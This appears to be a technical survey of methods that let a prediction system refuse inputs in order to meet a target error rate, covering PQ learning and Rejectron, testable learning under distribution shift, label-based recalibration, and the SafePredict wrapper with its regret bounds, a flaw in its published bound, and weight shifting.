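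New inputs with no counterpart in the old data cause a different failure. Suppose 40% of questions are now easy, 40% are hard and 20% concern a product that did not exist when the service collected its calibration set. If the service answers 90% of the questions about the product and gets half of those answers wrong, 18.5% of all its answers are wrong. The weighted estimate is again 7.5%, because the calibration set has no questions about the product and the estimate covers only the other 80% of questions. The true density ratio would reveal the gap, since it would average 0.8 over the calibration set instead of 1. But conformal weighting can use a ratio known only up to a constant factor, and rescaling the weights hides the difference.

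A wrapper could refuse any input unlike the old data, but it would need a definition of "unlike" that includes the dangerous inputs and excludes most of the others.

### PQ learning

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) defines a setting called PQ learning, in which a learner receives labelled training inputs from a distribution P and unlabelled test inputs from any other distribution Q. The learner returns a base model and a region of inputs in which to answer. It should answer only a small share of the test inputs wrongly and refuse only a small share of fresh draws from P. No method can limit refusals on Q in general, because Q may consist entirely of inputs that nobody could label from the training data.

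PQ learning assumes that the true labelling rule is the same for P and Q and belongs to a known class of classifiers with limited flexibility. It does not need a density ratio or any overlap between P and Q. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class. A class shatters a set of inputs if its classifiers can produce every possible assignment of the two labels to those inputs, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

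For example, classifiers that label numbers inside some interval positive and all others negative have VC dimension 2. They can label two numbers in all four possible ways, but they can't label three numbers in all eight, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.

Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals to show what the unlabelled inputs contribute. Suppose all 1,000 training numbers are negative. The interval of positive numbers, if there is one, lies in a gap between neighbouring training numbers, but the training data doesn't show which one. A model that always predicts negative makes no errors on the training data, yet an adversary who knows the interval can place every test input inside it, where the model is always wrong.

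Once the learner has 1,000 test inputs, it can count how many fall into each gap and refuse the gaps that contain more than 50. The true interval fits inside one gap, so at most 50 test inputs, or 5%, get a wrong answer. The learner rarely refuses ordinary inputs, because at most 19 gaps can contain more than 50 test inputs and none of the 1,000 training inputs fell into any of them. A rule fixed before the test inputs arrived would have to refuse nearly every gap to guarantee the same 5% limit.

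### How Rejectron works

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension:

1. Train a base model from the class that fits every training label.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with the base model on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share ε of all test inputs, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
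4. Otherwise stop, and answer all remaining inputs with the base model.

Each pass through step 3 removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε passes. With ε = 5%, Rejectron uses at most 19 rivals.

Step 2 can reuse the training routine from step 1. The learner makes an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each of the n training inputs, labelled as the base model labels them, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite label. A classifier that makes the fewest errors on this dataset agrees with the base model on every training input, because a single disagreement there would add n + 1 errors, more than getting all the test inputs wrong. Among the classifiers that agree with the base model on the training inputs, it disagrees with the base model on the most accepted test inputs.

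The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true labelling rule is in the class, agrees with the base model on every training input, and disagrees with it exactly where the base model is wrong. If more than a share ε of the test inputs were accepted and answered wrongly, the true rule would qualify as a rival, and Rejectron could not have stopped. The limit holds wherever the test inputs come from, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing the training data, the base model and the code.

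The limit on refusals concerns only P. Rejectron accepts every training input, since every rival agrees with the base model there. A region built from a few classifiers of low VC dimension cannot be shaped closely enough around n training inputs to leave out many other draws from P. With n labelled and n test inputs and VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of ordinary inputs refused is at most

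(1/n) × [(2d/ε) × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)].

A smaller ε therefore means more refusals. For d = 10 and δ = 5%, setting ε so that the limits on errors and refusals are about equal gives limits of 17% for n = 10,000, 6% for n = 100,000 and 2% for n = 1,000,000. With a million inputs of each kind and ε = 5%, the limit on refusals is below 1%. These figures apply to the test inputs Rejectron has already seen. For later draws from Q, the proven limits are looser, at about 20% for errors and 10% for refusals when n = 100,000.

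Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and distributions, the sum of errors and refusals under a shift cannot shrink faster than √(d/n), so better analysis could improve the constants but not the general rate. At that rate, cutting the sum to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many labelled examples. Without a shift, a learner's error in this setting shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to d/n.

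### From PQ learning to a target error rate

PQ learning limits wrong answers only as a fraction of all inputs, including those refused. To meet a target error rate among answered inputs, a user has to set ε to the target times the expected answer rate. This smaller ε increases refusals, so the answer rate may fall further.

The share of new inputs that the wrapper refuses depends on how much the distribution has changed. If no input is more than five times as common as before, the wrapper refuses new inputs at most five times as often as ordinary ones. In the easy/hard example, a wrapper that refuses 1% of ordinary questions would refuse at most 5% of the new ones. The density ratio matters here as it did for reweighting, but a large ratio now leads to refusals instead of a wrong estimate. The wrapper may refuse all inputs that have no counterpart in the old distribution.

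The assumption about the class is harder to meet. Suppose the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs from both distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that its error rate on new inputs and its refusal rate on ordinary inputs are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%. The bounds are also poorly suited to language models, since a class with a VC dimension of one million would need about 29 billion labelled examples to bring the bounds on both rates down to 5%. Like reweighting, PQ learning fails if the labelling rule changes. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a detector for illegal images after a change in the law.

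Rejectron also needs a batch of test inputs before it can determine which to refuse. That suits a detector that reviews a day's images overnight better than a service that must reply immediately.

A variant called URejectron chooses the region without using labels. It searches for two classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and refuses where they disagree. It works with any separately trained base model that fits the training data, so it is closer to a wrapper in the usual sense. However, it may refuse inputs that a method using the labels could accept.

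Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on handwritten letters. It trained one classifier to tell training images from test images and refused the images that looked most like test images. All 56,000 training images showed lower-case letters. In one test set, half of the images were capitals. For the other, they found one misclassified image for each of eight letters and added 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on either test set and refused few ordinary letters.

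They compared the simplified method with SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to refuse but without access to the test images. SelectiveNet had an error rate of only 0.8% on the capitals. On the set with copied errors, it refused only 24% of the images and had a reported error rate of 77%. The 77% probably describes the copies alone, because they were only half of the set. A good confidence score is not enough against an adversary, who can find one confident error and repeat it. But the simplified method has no proof, and a classifier can spot near-identical copies more easily than a varied attack.

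### Charging for refusals and rejecting whole test sets

PQ learning does not penalize refusing an unfamiliar input. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* that Kalai and Kanade studied a version in which every refusal has the same fixed penalty. This version applies Chow's penalty κ to refusals on inputs from a new distribution. With κ = 0.2, the learner should answer a group of unfamiliar inputs whenever it can show that fewer than 20% of its answers would be wrong.

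Rejectron can be slow because it relies on a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any dataset. For many simple classes of classifier, this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan therefore proposed testable learning under distribution shift in 2024. The learner either returns a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution or rejects the whole test set. If the training and test distributions are the same, it must accept with high probability. Efficient algorithms exist for halfspaces, which are classifiers that divide the inputs with a line or plane, provided the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian.

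Rejecting a whole test set is a blunt form of refusal. A service would turn away its easy questions along with the hard ones, so one might expect the task to be computationally easier than deciding input by input. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that it is not, if the learner has to work for every training distribution. They show how to turn any efficient testable learner into an efficient PQ learner:

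1. Run the testable learner. If it accepts, use its classifier and refuse nothing.
2. If it rejects, its decision separates training inputs from test inputs, but only for a whole sample of m inputs. Replace the training inputs in a sample with test inputs one at a time. The probability of acceptance falls by some fixed amount over the m replacements, so at least one replacement accounts for 1/m of the fall. That replacement gives a test for single inputs that does slightly better than chance.
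3. Use such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and run the learner again in each region.
4. Continue until, in every region, the learner accepts or nearly all inputs come from one of the two distributions.

The final wrapper refuses in regions that contain almost only test inputs. It uses the learner's classifier where the learner accepted. In regions that contain almost only training inputs, it can give any answer, because few test inputs fall there.

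The result also means that known obstacles apply to testable learning. An efficient testable learner for halfspaces with arbitrary training distributions would solve a decades-old open problem about learning logical formulas. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner query the labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the test set. PQ learning of halfspaces is then efficient and needs no assumption about either distribution.

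### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop*, published in May 2026, extends PQ learning to systems that imitate an expert over many steps. The learner receives the expert's situations and actions from a training environment, but only the situations from a new one. For example, a driving system might have dashcam footage and steering data from one city, but only footage from another. The learner returns a policy and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new environment its expected cost before stopping should be close to the expert's over the same steps.

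Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would work, but the number of demonstrations needed would grow with H². The proposed algorithm, SeqRejectron, checks the whole path instead. It chooses a base policy and a few other policies that also match all the training demonstrations, then follows the base policy until one of the others disagrees with it, at which point it stops.

A symmetry argument much like the one behind conformal prediction shows that a few rivals are enough. If 19 rivals and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over policies, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the challenger is strictly first at most 5% of the time. A result from game theory then gives one random way of choosing the rivals that keeps this 5% limit for every possible challenger, including the unknown expert. The number of demonstrations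 needed no longer grows with H if the policies are deterministic and the total loss over a run is bounded. For policies that choose actions at random, the number needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, instead of 1/ε².

### Recalibrating on labels after each shift

By contrast, the wrapper in *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) waits for labels from the new distribution. It is built for language models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort customer messages by topic. The wrapper combines several signs of uncertainty into a risk score and sets its threshold with a high-probability test at δ = 10%. When the distribution changes, it collects a labelled batch, retrains the model if that improves accuracy, and sets a new threshold for the new data.

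Saeed and colleagues compared rules before any such batch arrived, using nine shifted settings, three random seeds each, and a target error rate of 10%. With the smaller of two Qwen3 models, the error rate exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests under a threshold on the highest option probability, and in 4 under their full wrapper, which answered 33% of inputs. With the larger model, it exceeded the target in 5 tests under the threshold and 6 under the wrapper, which answered 60% of inputs. A better score clearly helped the smaller model, but tests with different seeds shared items, so the counts are only a rough guide. At a 5% target, the wrapper refused nearly every shifted input.

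Unlabelled inputs contributed little in these experiments. Ranking new inputs by their distance from the old data identified errors barely better than chance. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, the distance measure flagged none of these questions because the question text was unchanged, and the wrapper still answered about 60% of them. These results cover one simple distance measure, not Rejectron, which uses disagreement between classifiers. They do show that how unfamiliar an input is can be largely unrelated to whether the model answers it wrongly.

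For each new kind of data, the wrapper then received 560 labelled examples and used 160 of them to set the new threshold. The table gives the results for one seed at the 10% target after the last stage.

| Data | Answer rate, 0.6B model | Error rate among answers, 0.6B model | Answer rate, 4B model | Error rate among answers, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 64.5% | 11.6% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
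| Bank customers' requests, 77 options | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Financial tweets, 20 options | 1.2% | 40% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| General requests, half matching no listed topic | 44.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 3.5% |

The labels helped most with the general requests, all of which the wrapper had refused when its thresholds came from the original data. The high error rates for the financial tweets come from very few answers, about 2 errors in 5 for the smaller model and 6 in 22 for the larger. Two errors in 5 could easily be chance, but six or more in 22 would occur less than 2% of the time if the true error rate were 10%. Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 examples fragile.

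The guarantee covers a new kind of data only after its labelled batch arrives. Until then, the wrapper can switch to a stricter threshold when the stream of inputs and predictions looks unusual. On MMLU questions, this reduced the share of simulated streams that exceeded the target from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one.

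## SafePredict: weighing the base model against refusal

The thresholds in the last two sections all depend on some connection between past data and new inputs. SafePredict, a wrapper by Kocak and colleagues, requires no such connection. It computes a single probability of answering from the base model's losses (0 for a right prediction, 1 for a wrong one), without using the inputs or confidence scores. This probability rises after right predictions and falls after wrong ones.

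### The algorithm

SafePredict adapts exponential weighting, a method for choosing among several predictors, called experts. The method gives each expert a weight and, in each round, follows one expert chosen with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), so an expert with high losses soon has little influence. The learning rate η is a positive number that sets how fast the weights respond to losses.

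SafePredict has two experts. One is the base model. The other is fictitious: it refuses every input and has a loss of ε in every round. Let w be the base model's share of the total weight, starting at some w₁ between 0 and 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Send the base model's prediction with probability w, and refuse otherwise.
2. Observe the true label and record the base model's loss ℓ, even after a refusal.
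3. Replace w with w e^(−ηℓ) / [w e^(−ηℓ) + (1 − w) e^(−ηε)].

Suppose ε = 10%, η = 0.5 and w = 0.5. The always-refusing expert's weight is multiplied by e^(−0.05) = 0.951 whether or not the base model is right. If the base model is right, its own weight stays the same and w rises to 1/(1 + 0.951) = 0.51. If it is wrong, its weight is multiplied by e^(−0.5) = 0.607 and w falls to 0.607/(0.607 + 0.951) = 0.39.

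The update is easier to follow in terms of the odds of answering, w/(1 − w). The new w and the new 1 − w have the same denominator, which cancels, so each round multiplies the odds by e^(η(ε − ℓ)). After t rounds in which the base model's losses add up to L,

ln[w/(1 − w)] = ln[w₁/(1 − w₁)] + η(εt − L).

In the example, a correct prediction adds 0.05 to the log-odds and a wrong one subtracts 0.45, so nine correct predictions offset one error. The log-odds depend on the total of past errors, not their order.

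The quantity L − εt is the running account from the first section, calculated as if the wrapper had answered every input. With w₁ = 0.5, SafePredict is more likely to answer than refuse exactly when the base model has made fewer errors than the target allows. At η = 0.5, it answers with probability 99.3% if the base model has made ten fewer errors than the target allows, and 0.7% if it has made ten more.

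### Why the error rate approaches the target

Suppose the wrapper runs for T rounds. Let T* be the expected number of answers, which is the sum of w over all rounds, and let L* be the expected number of wrong answers, which is the sum of wℓ. Both expectations are over the wrapper's coin tosses only. The error rate among answers is L*/T*, so we need an upper bound on L* − εT*.

If each refusal counts as a loss of ε, SafePredict's expected total loss is L* + ε(T − T*), and the always-refusing expert's is εT. The difference, L* − εT*, is both the wrapper's expected running account and its regret against that expert. A limit on this regret therefore limits the error rate among answers, which is why the always-refusing expert's loss has to be ε in each round.

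To bound the regret, Kocak and colleagues use an auxiliary quantity called the mix loss, which they take from de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*. In each round it is

m = −(1/η) ln[w e^(−ηℓ) + (1 − w) e^(−ηε)].

The bracket is the factor by which the total weight of the two experts shrinks in that round. If the total weight starts at 1, the product of the brackets over all rounds is the total weight left at the end:

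e^(−ηM) = w₁ e^(−ηL) + (1 − w₁) e^(−ηεT),

where M is the sum of the mix losses and L is now the base model's loss over all T rounds. The right-hand side is at least as large as its second term, however badly the base model has done. Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ εT + (1/η) ln[1/(1 − w₁)].

The total mix loss exceeds the always-refusing expert's loss by at most a constant. This step replaces the earlier proofs' assumptions about the data.

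The expected loss in a round, wℓ + (1 − w)ε, is somewhat higher than the mix loss. The gap is zero when w is 0 or 1, because the wrapper then follows one expert for certain. Otherwise, provided η is not too large, it is at most

η w(1 − w)(ℓ − ε)² ≤ η w(1 − w)(1 − ε)².

The sum of w(1 − w) over all rounds is the variance of the number of answers, V*. Adding the two parts gives the main inequality:

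L* − εT* ≤ (1/η) ln[1/(1 − w₁)] + (1 − ε)² η V*.

Kocak's *Reliable Online Prediction with Refuse Option* reduces the whole proof to the same two facts: the constant bound on the mix loss and the bound on the gap.

A small η makes the first term large and a large η makes the second term large. With the η that minimises their sum,

L*/T* ≤ ε + 2(1 − ε) √(V* ln[1/(1 − w₁)]) / T*.

For ε = 5% and w₁ = 0.5, the error rate exceeds the target by at most 1.58 × (√V*)/T*. Since V* is at most T*, the excess after 10,000 expected answers is at most 1.6 percentage points. If the wrapper's probability of answering was close to 0 or 1 in most rounds, so that V* is only 100, the limit falls to 0.16 points.

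### Why the standard regret bound is too weak

Exponential weighting has a well-known regret bound that holds on every sequence. The bound uses a simpler limit on the gap, η/8 per round, and equals √(T ln(2)/2) with the best η for two equally weighted experts. SafePredict needs a bound on regret against the always-refusing expert, so this one might seem to be enough.

This bound adds η/8 for every round, including those in which the wrapper is almost certain to refuse. Over a million inputs it permits 589 more wrong answers than the target allows, so if the base model is poor and the wrapper gives only 500 answers, all of them may be wrong. The variance bound limits the excess over the target to 7.1 percentage points for 500 expected answers, because a round in which w is close to zero adds almost nothing to V*.

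More inputs would not necessarily tighten the standard bound. Kocak and colleagues point out that the number of answers might grow without limit but no faster than √T. The excess that the bound permits would then never shrink to zero, and the wrapper would not be provably valid.

### Setting the learning rate

A fixed learning rate does not guarantee validity. Suppose ε = 5%, η = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.5, and the base model is wrong on predictions 1, 21, 41 and so on. Each error lowers w from 0.50 to 0.38, and the next 19 correct predictions bring it back to 0.50 before the next error. In every cycle of 20 inputs, the wrapper gives 8.8 answers on average, 0.5 of them wrong. Its error rate among answers converges to 5.7%, although the base model's error rate is exactly 5%. The wrapper does worse than the base model because its probability of answering is always highest when the base model makes an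 error.

With η = 0.05 the error rate in this example would be about 5.1%. The excess disappears only if η shrinks as V* grows, and the best η depends on the final value of V*, which nobody knows in advance. Kocak and colleagues handle this with the doubling trick, a standard device for online algorithms:

1. Guess a small value for V*, such as 2, and use the η that would be best if the guess were right.
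2. Run SafePredict and add up w(1 − w) as the rounds pass.
3. When the sum exceeds the guess, double the guess, divide η by √2, set w back to w₁ and start the sum again from zero.

The main inequality applies to each block between restarts. The bound on the excess grows by a factor of √2 from one block to the next, so the total excess over all blocks is at most √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.4, times the bound for the last block. The published proof assumes that the last guess is at most V*. With w₁ = 0.5, it can be as large as V* + 2, but this difference matters only early on.

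Restarting discards the base model's record, but two methods adjust η without restarting, and both apply directly to SafePredict's two experts. In *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007) lower η gradually according to the variance of the losses so far. De Rooij and colleagues propose AdaHedge, which with two experts sets η to ln 2 divided by the total gap so far between the expected loss and the mix loss. The table gives each method's limit on L* − εT* when the experts start with equal weights, and the excess error rate that limit permits for ε = 5%, V* = 2,500 and T* = 10,000.

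| Learning rate | Limit on excess wrong answers | Excess error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed η, chosen in hindsight | 1.7(1 − ε)√V* | 0.8 points |
| Doubling trick | 5.7(1 − ε)√V* | 2.7 points |
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | 3.3(1 − ε)√V* + 1.9 | 1.6 points |
| AdaHedge | 1.7(1 − ε)√V* + 2.9 | 0.8 points |

AdaHedge nearly matches the best fixed learning rate without requiring the value of V*. This compares only the proven bounds at equal V* and T*, because the two rules would give different probabilities of answering on the same data.

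### When refusals stop

A valid wrapper could refuse everything, so Kocak and colleagues also prove a theorem about the answer rate. It follows from the formula for the log-odds, which implies

1 − w ≤ [(1 − w₁)/w₁] × e^(−η(εt − L)).

If the base model's long-run error rate is below ε, then εt − L eventually grows in proportion to t. The probability of refusing then shrinks exponentially, so its sum over an infinite stream, which is the expected number of refusals, is finite. For example, with ε = 5%, η = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.5, a base model that is wrong on 2% of inputs at regular intervals causes roughly 45 refusals in total, however long the stream.

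By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the number of refusals in an individual run is then also finite with probability 1. Kocak and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that the number of refusals almost surely never exceeds a fixed bound. That does not follow, because an unlucky series of coin tosses can produce any number of refusals.

The theorem also permits learning rates that shrink with the length of the stream, as long as ηT grows without limit. The number of refusals is roughly proportional to 1/η, so with these rates it keeps growing with T instead of staying finite. With η = 1/√T and a million inputs, η is 0.001, and the base model with 2% errors causes about 23,000 refusals, or 2.3% of inputs. This share tends to zero as T grows. The doubling trick avoids the growth in refusals. Once the base model's error rate so far is well below the target, w stays close to 1, the sum of w(1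 − w) stops growing, and no further restarts lower η.

When the base model's error rate is above the target, the same formula makes the probability of answering shrink exponentially. If the model is wrong on 10% of inputs at regular intervals, SafePredict gives roughly 30 answers and then practically stops. This is unavoidable if the errors are unpredictable, because the first section showed that a wrapper valid on all data can then give only finitely many answers.

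SafePredict uses the same weight w for easy and hard questions, so it may refuse both when a confidence threshold would have let the easy one be answered safely. Kocak therefore proposes running SafePredict on top of such a threshold. When confidence falls below the threshold, SafePredict refuses and leaves w unchanged. Otherwise, it treats the prediction as it would any other from the base model. If the threshold lowers the error rate from 10% to 3%, SafePredict will refuse only finitely many of the predictions that pass it. If the data change and the threshold fails, SafePredict starts to refuse these predictions, and the guarantee still holds.

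### Where the published bound fails

The main inequality requires η to be "not too large", but the 2017 theorem allows any η above 0. The following case shows that the condition is necessary. Suppose ε = 5%, η = 20, the always-refusing expert starts with a weight of 0.001, and the base model's first prediction is wrong.

After this one round, the expected number of answers is 0.999 and the expected number of wrong answers is also 0.999. The error rate among answers is 100%, which is 0.95 above the target. The theorem limits the excess to

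ln(1000)/(20 × 0.999) + 0.95² × 20 × 0.001 = 0.346 + 0.018 = 0.36.

The mistake is in the limit on the gap between expected loss and mix loss. The expected loss in this round is 0.999 and the mix loss is 0.395, so the gap is 0.60, while the proof claims that it is at most 0.018. Kocak and colleagues cite de Rooij and colleagues for this claim, but the lemma there is different. For losses between 0 and 1, it limits the gap to

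[(e^η − η − 1)/η] × (variance of the loss),

while SafePredict's proof has η in place of the first factor. The two versions agree well enough for small η, where the factor is close to η/2. It is at most η as long as e^η ≤ 1 + η + η², which holds up to η = 1.79. At η = 20 it is about 24 million.

The theorem therefore becomes correct if η is capped at 1.79. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a similar lemma with a lower cap and a smaller constant. They show that the gap is at most 0.72η times the variance for η up to 1.

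The revised version has the same theorem and lemma, still without a cap. Kocak and colleagues add a second bound, based on the method of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, with a learning rate that never exceeds 1/2. They claim this limits the excess to 25/T* + 4√V*/T* for any starting weights. But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues assume equal starting weights, and the bound can fail without them. If the always-refusing expert starts with a weight of 10⁻²⁰ and the base model is always wrong, SafePredict gives about 97 answers, all wrong, before w falls close to zero. At ε = 5% the excess is again 0.95, while the bound permits only 0.32.

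The formula for the best η can also exceed the cap when V* is tiny, because it divides by √V*. In the example with one wrong prediction, V* is about 0.001, so the formula gives η = 87, and the optimised bound permits an excess of only 0.16.

Equal starting weights remove the problem. The two experts' losses never differ by more than 1 − ε, so η(1 − ε) ≤ 1.79 is sufficient. With w₁ = 0.5, the first round alone adds 0.25 to V*, and the formula gives η(1 − ε) ≤ √(ln(2)/0.25) = 1.67. The doubling trick starts even lower, at 0.59. Kocak and colleagues used equal starting weights in their experiments, so the flaw does not affect those runs. It also does not affect validity in the limit, because η shrinks as V* grows, and if V* stays bounded, the flaw adds only a constant number of excess errors.

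### A constant excess in exchange for more refusals

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also study another update, called prod, which allows a stronger guarantee. It multiplies each weight by 1 + η × payoff instead of by an exponential. Let the base model's payoff be ε − ℓ and the always-refusing expert's payoff be 0, so that the refusing expert's weight never changes.

If both weights start at 1, the total starts at 2 and can never fall below 1. In each round the total is multiplied by 1 + ηw(ε − ℓ). The logarithm of this factor is at most ηw(ε − ℓ), and these terms add up to η(εT* − L*). The total weight falls by at most half, so η(εT* − L*) is at least −ln 2, which means that

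L* − εT* ≤ ln(2)/η.

The right-hand side does not depend on T, T* or V*. With η = 0.5, the expected number of wrong answers is never more than 1.4 above what the target allows. SafePredict's limit, by contrast, grows with √V*.

The drawback is a stricter standard for the base model. At ε = 5% and η = 0.5, a right prediction multiplies the model's weight by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525, so it takes about 26 right predictions to offset one wrong one, instead of 19. A base model with a long-run error rate between 3.7% and 5% therefore loses nearly all its weight, and the wrapper refuses almost every input, although the model meets the target. With the same model, SafePredict would eventually answer nearly everything. Lowering η to 0.1 moves the limit from 3.7% to 4.8% and raises the permitted excess to 6.9 wrong answers. This wrapper looks like a better choice than SafePredict for a service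 that expects its base model to be either clearly good enough or clearly not.

### What the guarantee still assumes

SafePredict's guarantee does not depend on how the inputs and labels arise, but its proof has several other conditions, even though Kocak and colleagues say that the guarantee requires no assumptions about the data or the base model.

Losses must lie between 0 and 1. Values in between are allowed, so a half-right answer can have a loss of 0.5, but an unbounded squared error would need a cap. The target ε must be below 1/2 so that (ℓ − ε)² never exceeds (1 − ε)² for any loss ℓ. A higher target would only change the constant, and few users would want one.

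SafePredict requires full feedback, which most real services don't have. If labels arrive only for answered inputs, the wrapper cannot carry out step 2 of the algorithm after a refusal, so these services need a different method. When SafePredict is applied after a confidence threshold, it needs labels only for the inputs that pass the threshold.

In the revised version, Kocak and colleagues allow the adversary to see past inputs, labels, predictions and probabilities of answering before it picks the next input, but not the outcomes of the coin tosses that decide whether the wrapper answers. The proof also covers a slightly stronger adversary. The main inequality holds for every sequence of losses, so it still holds if the adversary picks each loss after seeing whether the wrapper answered in earlier rounds, as long as the current toss stays hidden.

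The guarantee also concerns expected numbers, while a user has only one run. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that, with high probability, the actual regret exceeds its expected value by at most an amount of about the same order as the bound, √V* times a logarithmic factor. In the table's example, with V* = 2,500 and 10,000 answers, the coin tosses give the running account a standard deviation of at most 48 errors, or about half a percentage point. Over a long run with many answers, the expected and actual error rates therefore differ only modestly.

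The error rate among answers can be far above the target ε when SafePredict answers only a few times. Suppose the base model is always wrong, with ε = 5%, η = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.5. The probability of answering in the first five rounds is 0.50, 0.38, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.13. Over an infinite stream, SafePredict gives about 1.7 answers on average. All of them are wrong, so the error rate among answers stays at 100%.

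This doesn't contradict the theorem. The main inequality permits an excess of 1.9 wrong answers here, and the actual excess is 1.6, but neither figure is very informative about an error rate based on so few answers. The revised definition of validity explicitly includes wrappers like this one, for which T* stays bounded. A user who sees only wrong answers may find the word "valid" misleading, but the harm is small because the wrapper gives fewer than two wrong answers on average before it stops answering.

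The learning rate η determines how many wrong answers the wrapper lets through before it stops answering. With η = 0.01 instead of 0.5, the same base model would give about 73 wrong answers. A low rate limits the excess errors on long streams where the error rate is close to the target, but it makes the wrapper slow to react to a base model that is useless from the start.

SafePredict is also slow to resume answering after the base model improves. Suppose the base model is wrong on 15% of the first 1,000 inputs and then never again. At ε = 5%, it has made 100 more errors than the target allows, and each correct prediction offsets only 0.05 of an error. The probability of answering therefore takes another 2,000 correct predictions to return to its starting value, whatever the value of η. To address this, Kocak and colleagues add a variant that shifts a small part of the refusal weight back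 to the base model in every round.

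## Answering again after the base model's error rate changes

A base model's error rate is often high at first, when the model has few training examples, and it can jump when the data change. SafePredict is slow to resume answering after a bad period, so it may refuse far more inputs than it needs to. Kocak and colleagues give the example of a base model with an error rate of 3ε in the first half of a stream and ε/2 in the second. Ideally, the wrapper would refuse throughout the first half and answer throughout the second.

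With w₁ = 0.5, the log-odds of answering after t inputs and L errors are η(εt − L). Suppose ε = 5%, η = 0.5 and the stream has T = 10,000 inputs. Halfway through, the base model has made 750 errors, 500 more than the target allows, so the log-odds are −250. In the second half it makes 125 errors, 125 fewer than the target allows, which reduces the excess to 375 and brings the log-odds to −187.5. SafePredict therefore refuses almost every input until the end of the stream.

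Another 15,000 inputs would have to arrive before w returned to one half. The doubling trick doesn't help, because the sum of w(1 − w) that triggers its restarts stops growing once w is close to zero.

### Weight shifting

Kocak and colleagues' solution is to move a small share α of the refusing expert's weight to the base model after every update:

w ← α + (1 − α) × w e^(−ηℓ) / [w e^(−ηℓ) + (1 − w) e^(−ηε)].

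Weight shifting keeps the probability of answering at or above α. The idea comes from the Fixed Share algorithm in Herbster and Warmuth's *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), which follows the best expert as it changes over time. Fixed Share redistributes weight among all experts, while weight shifting moves it only from refusing to answering.

A lemma describes how fast the wrapper recovers. Let t₀ be any round, and let L₀ be the number of errors the base model makes between t₀ and t. Then

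1 − w ≤ [(1 − α)/α] × e^(η(L₀ − ε′(t − t₀))), where ε′ = ε + α/η.

Only errors after t₀ appear in the exponent. Earlier errors contribute at most the factor (1 − α)/α, because w is at least α at t₀ however many there were. In the example, with α = 1/T = 0.0001, w returns to 50% within about 790 inputs of the improvement and reaches 99% within about 1,100. If the errors in the bad half are independent, the shifted weight causes only about 14 extra answers in that half, two of them wrong.

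### The effect on the guarantee

Weight shifting changes the algorithm, so the proof for basic SafePredict no longer applies directly. Kocak and colleagues recover it by showing that the new wrapper still uses exponential weighting, but over a much larger set of fictitious experts. Each expert follows a fixed schedule for whether to answer or refuse in each round, and there are 2ᵀ such schedules over T rounds.

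The starting weight of a schedule is the probability that a random process would produce it. The process answers in the first round with probability w₁. While it is refusing, it switches to answering with probability α per round, and it never switches back. Only T + 1 schedules therefore have any weight: those that refuse up to some round and answer from then on, plus the one that always refuses. Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues prove by induction in *Supplementary Material* that the total weight of the schedules that answer in a given round equals w.

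The always-refusing schedule starts with weight (1 − w₁)(1 − α)^(T−1), instead of 1 − w₁. With this smaller weight in the old proof, the main inequality becomes, for α < 1/2,

L* − εT* ≤ (1/η)(ln[1/(1 − w₁)] + αT + α²T) + (1 − ε)² η V*,

where L* is again the expected number of wrong answers, T* the expected number of answers and V* the variance of that number. With the best η,

L*/T* ≤ ε + 2(1 − ε) √(V*(ln[1/(1 − w₁)] + αT + α²T)) / T*.

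For w₁ = 0.5 and the same V* and T*, the limit on the excess is 1.6 times its value without shifting when α = 1/T and 3.9 times that value when α = 10/T.

The best η also rises with αT. At α = 10/T, the doubling trick starts with η(1 − ε) = 2.3, above the proof's cap of 1.79. From the second block on, η is below the cap, so exceeding it in the first block can add only a constant number of wrong answers.

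The general version of the algorithm also caps w at β. The bound does not depend on β, and Kocak and colleagues set it to 1 to get as many answers as possible, but the wrapper then reacts slowly when a good model turns bad. With ε = 5% and η = 0.5, after 5,000 right predictions it takes about 263 wrong ones in a row to bring w down to one half. With β = 0.999 it would take about seven, but the wrapper would refuse about 4% of inputs even while the base model was always right.

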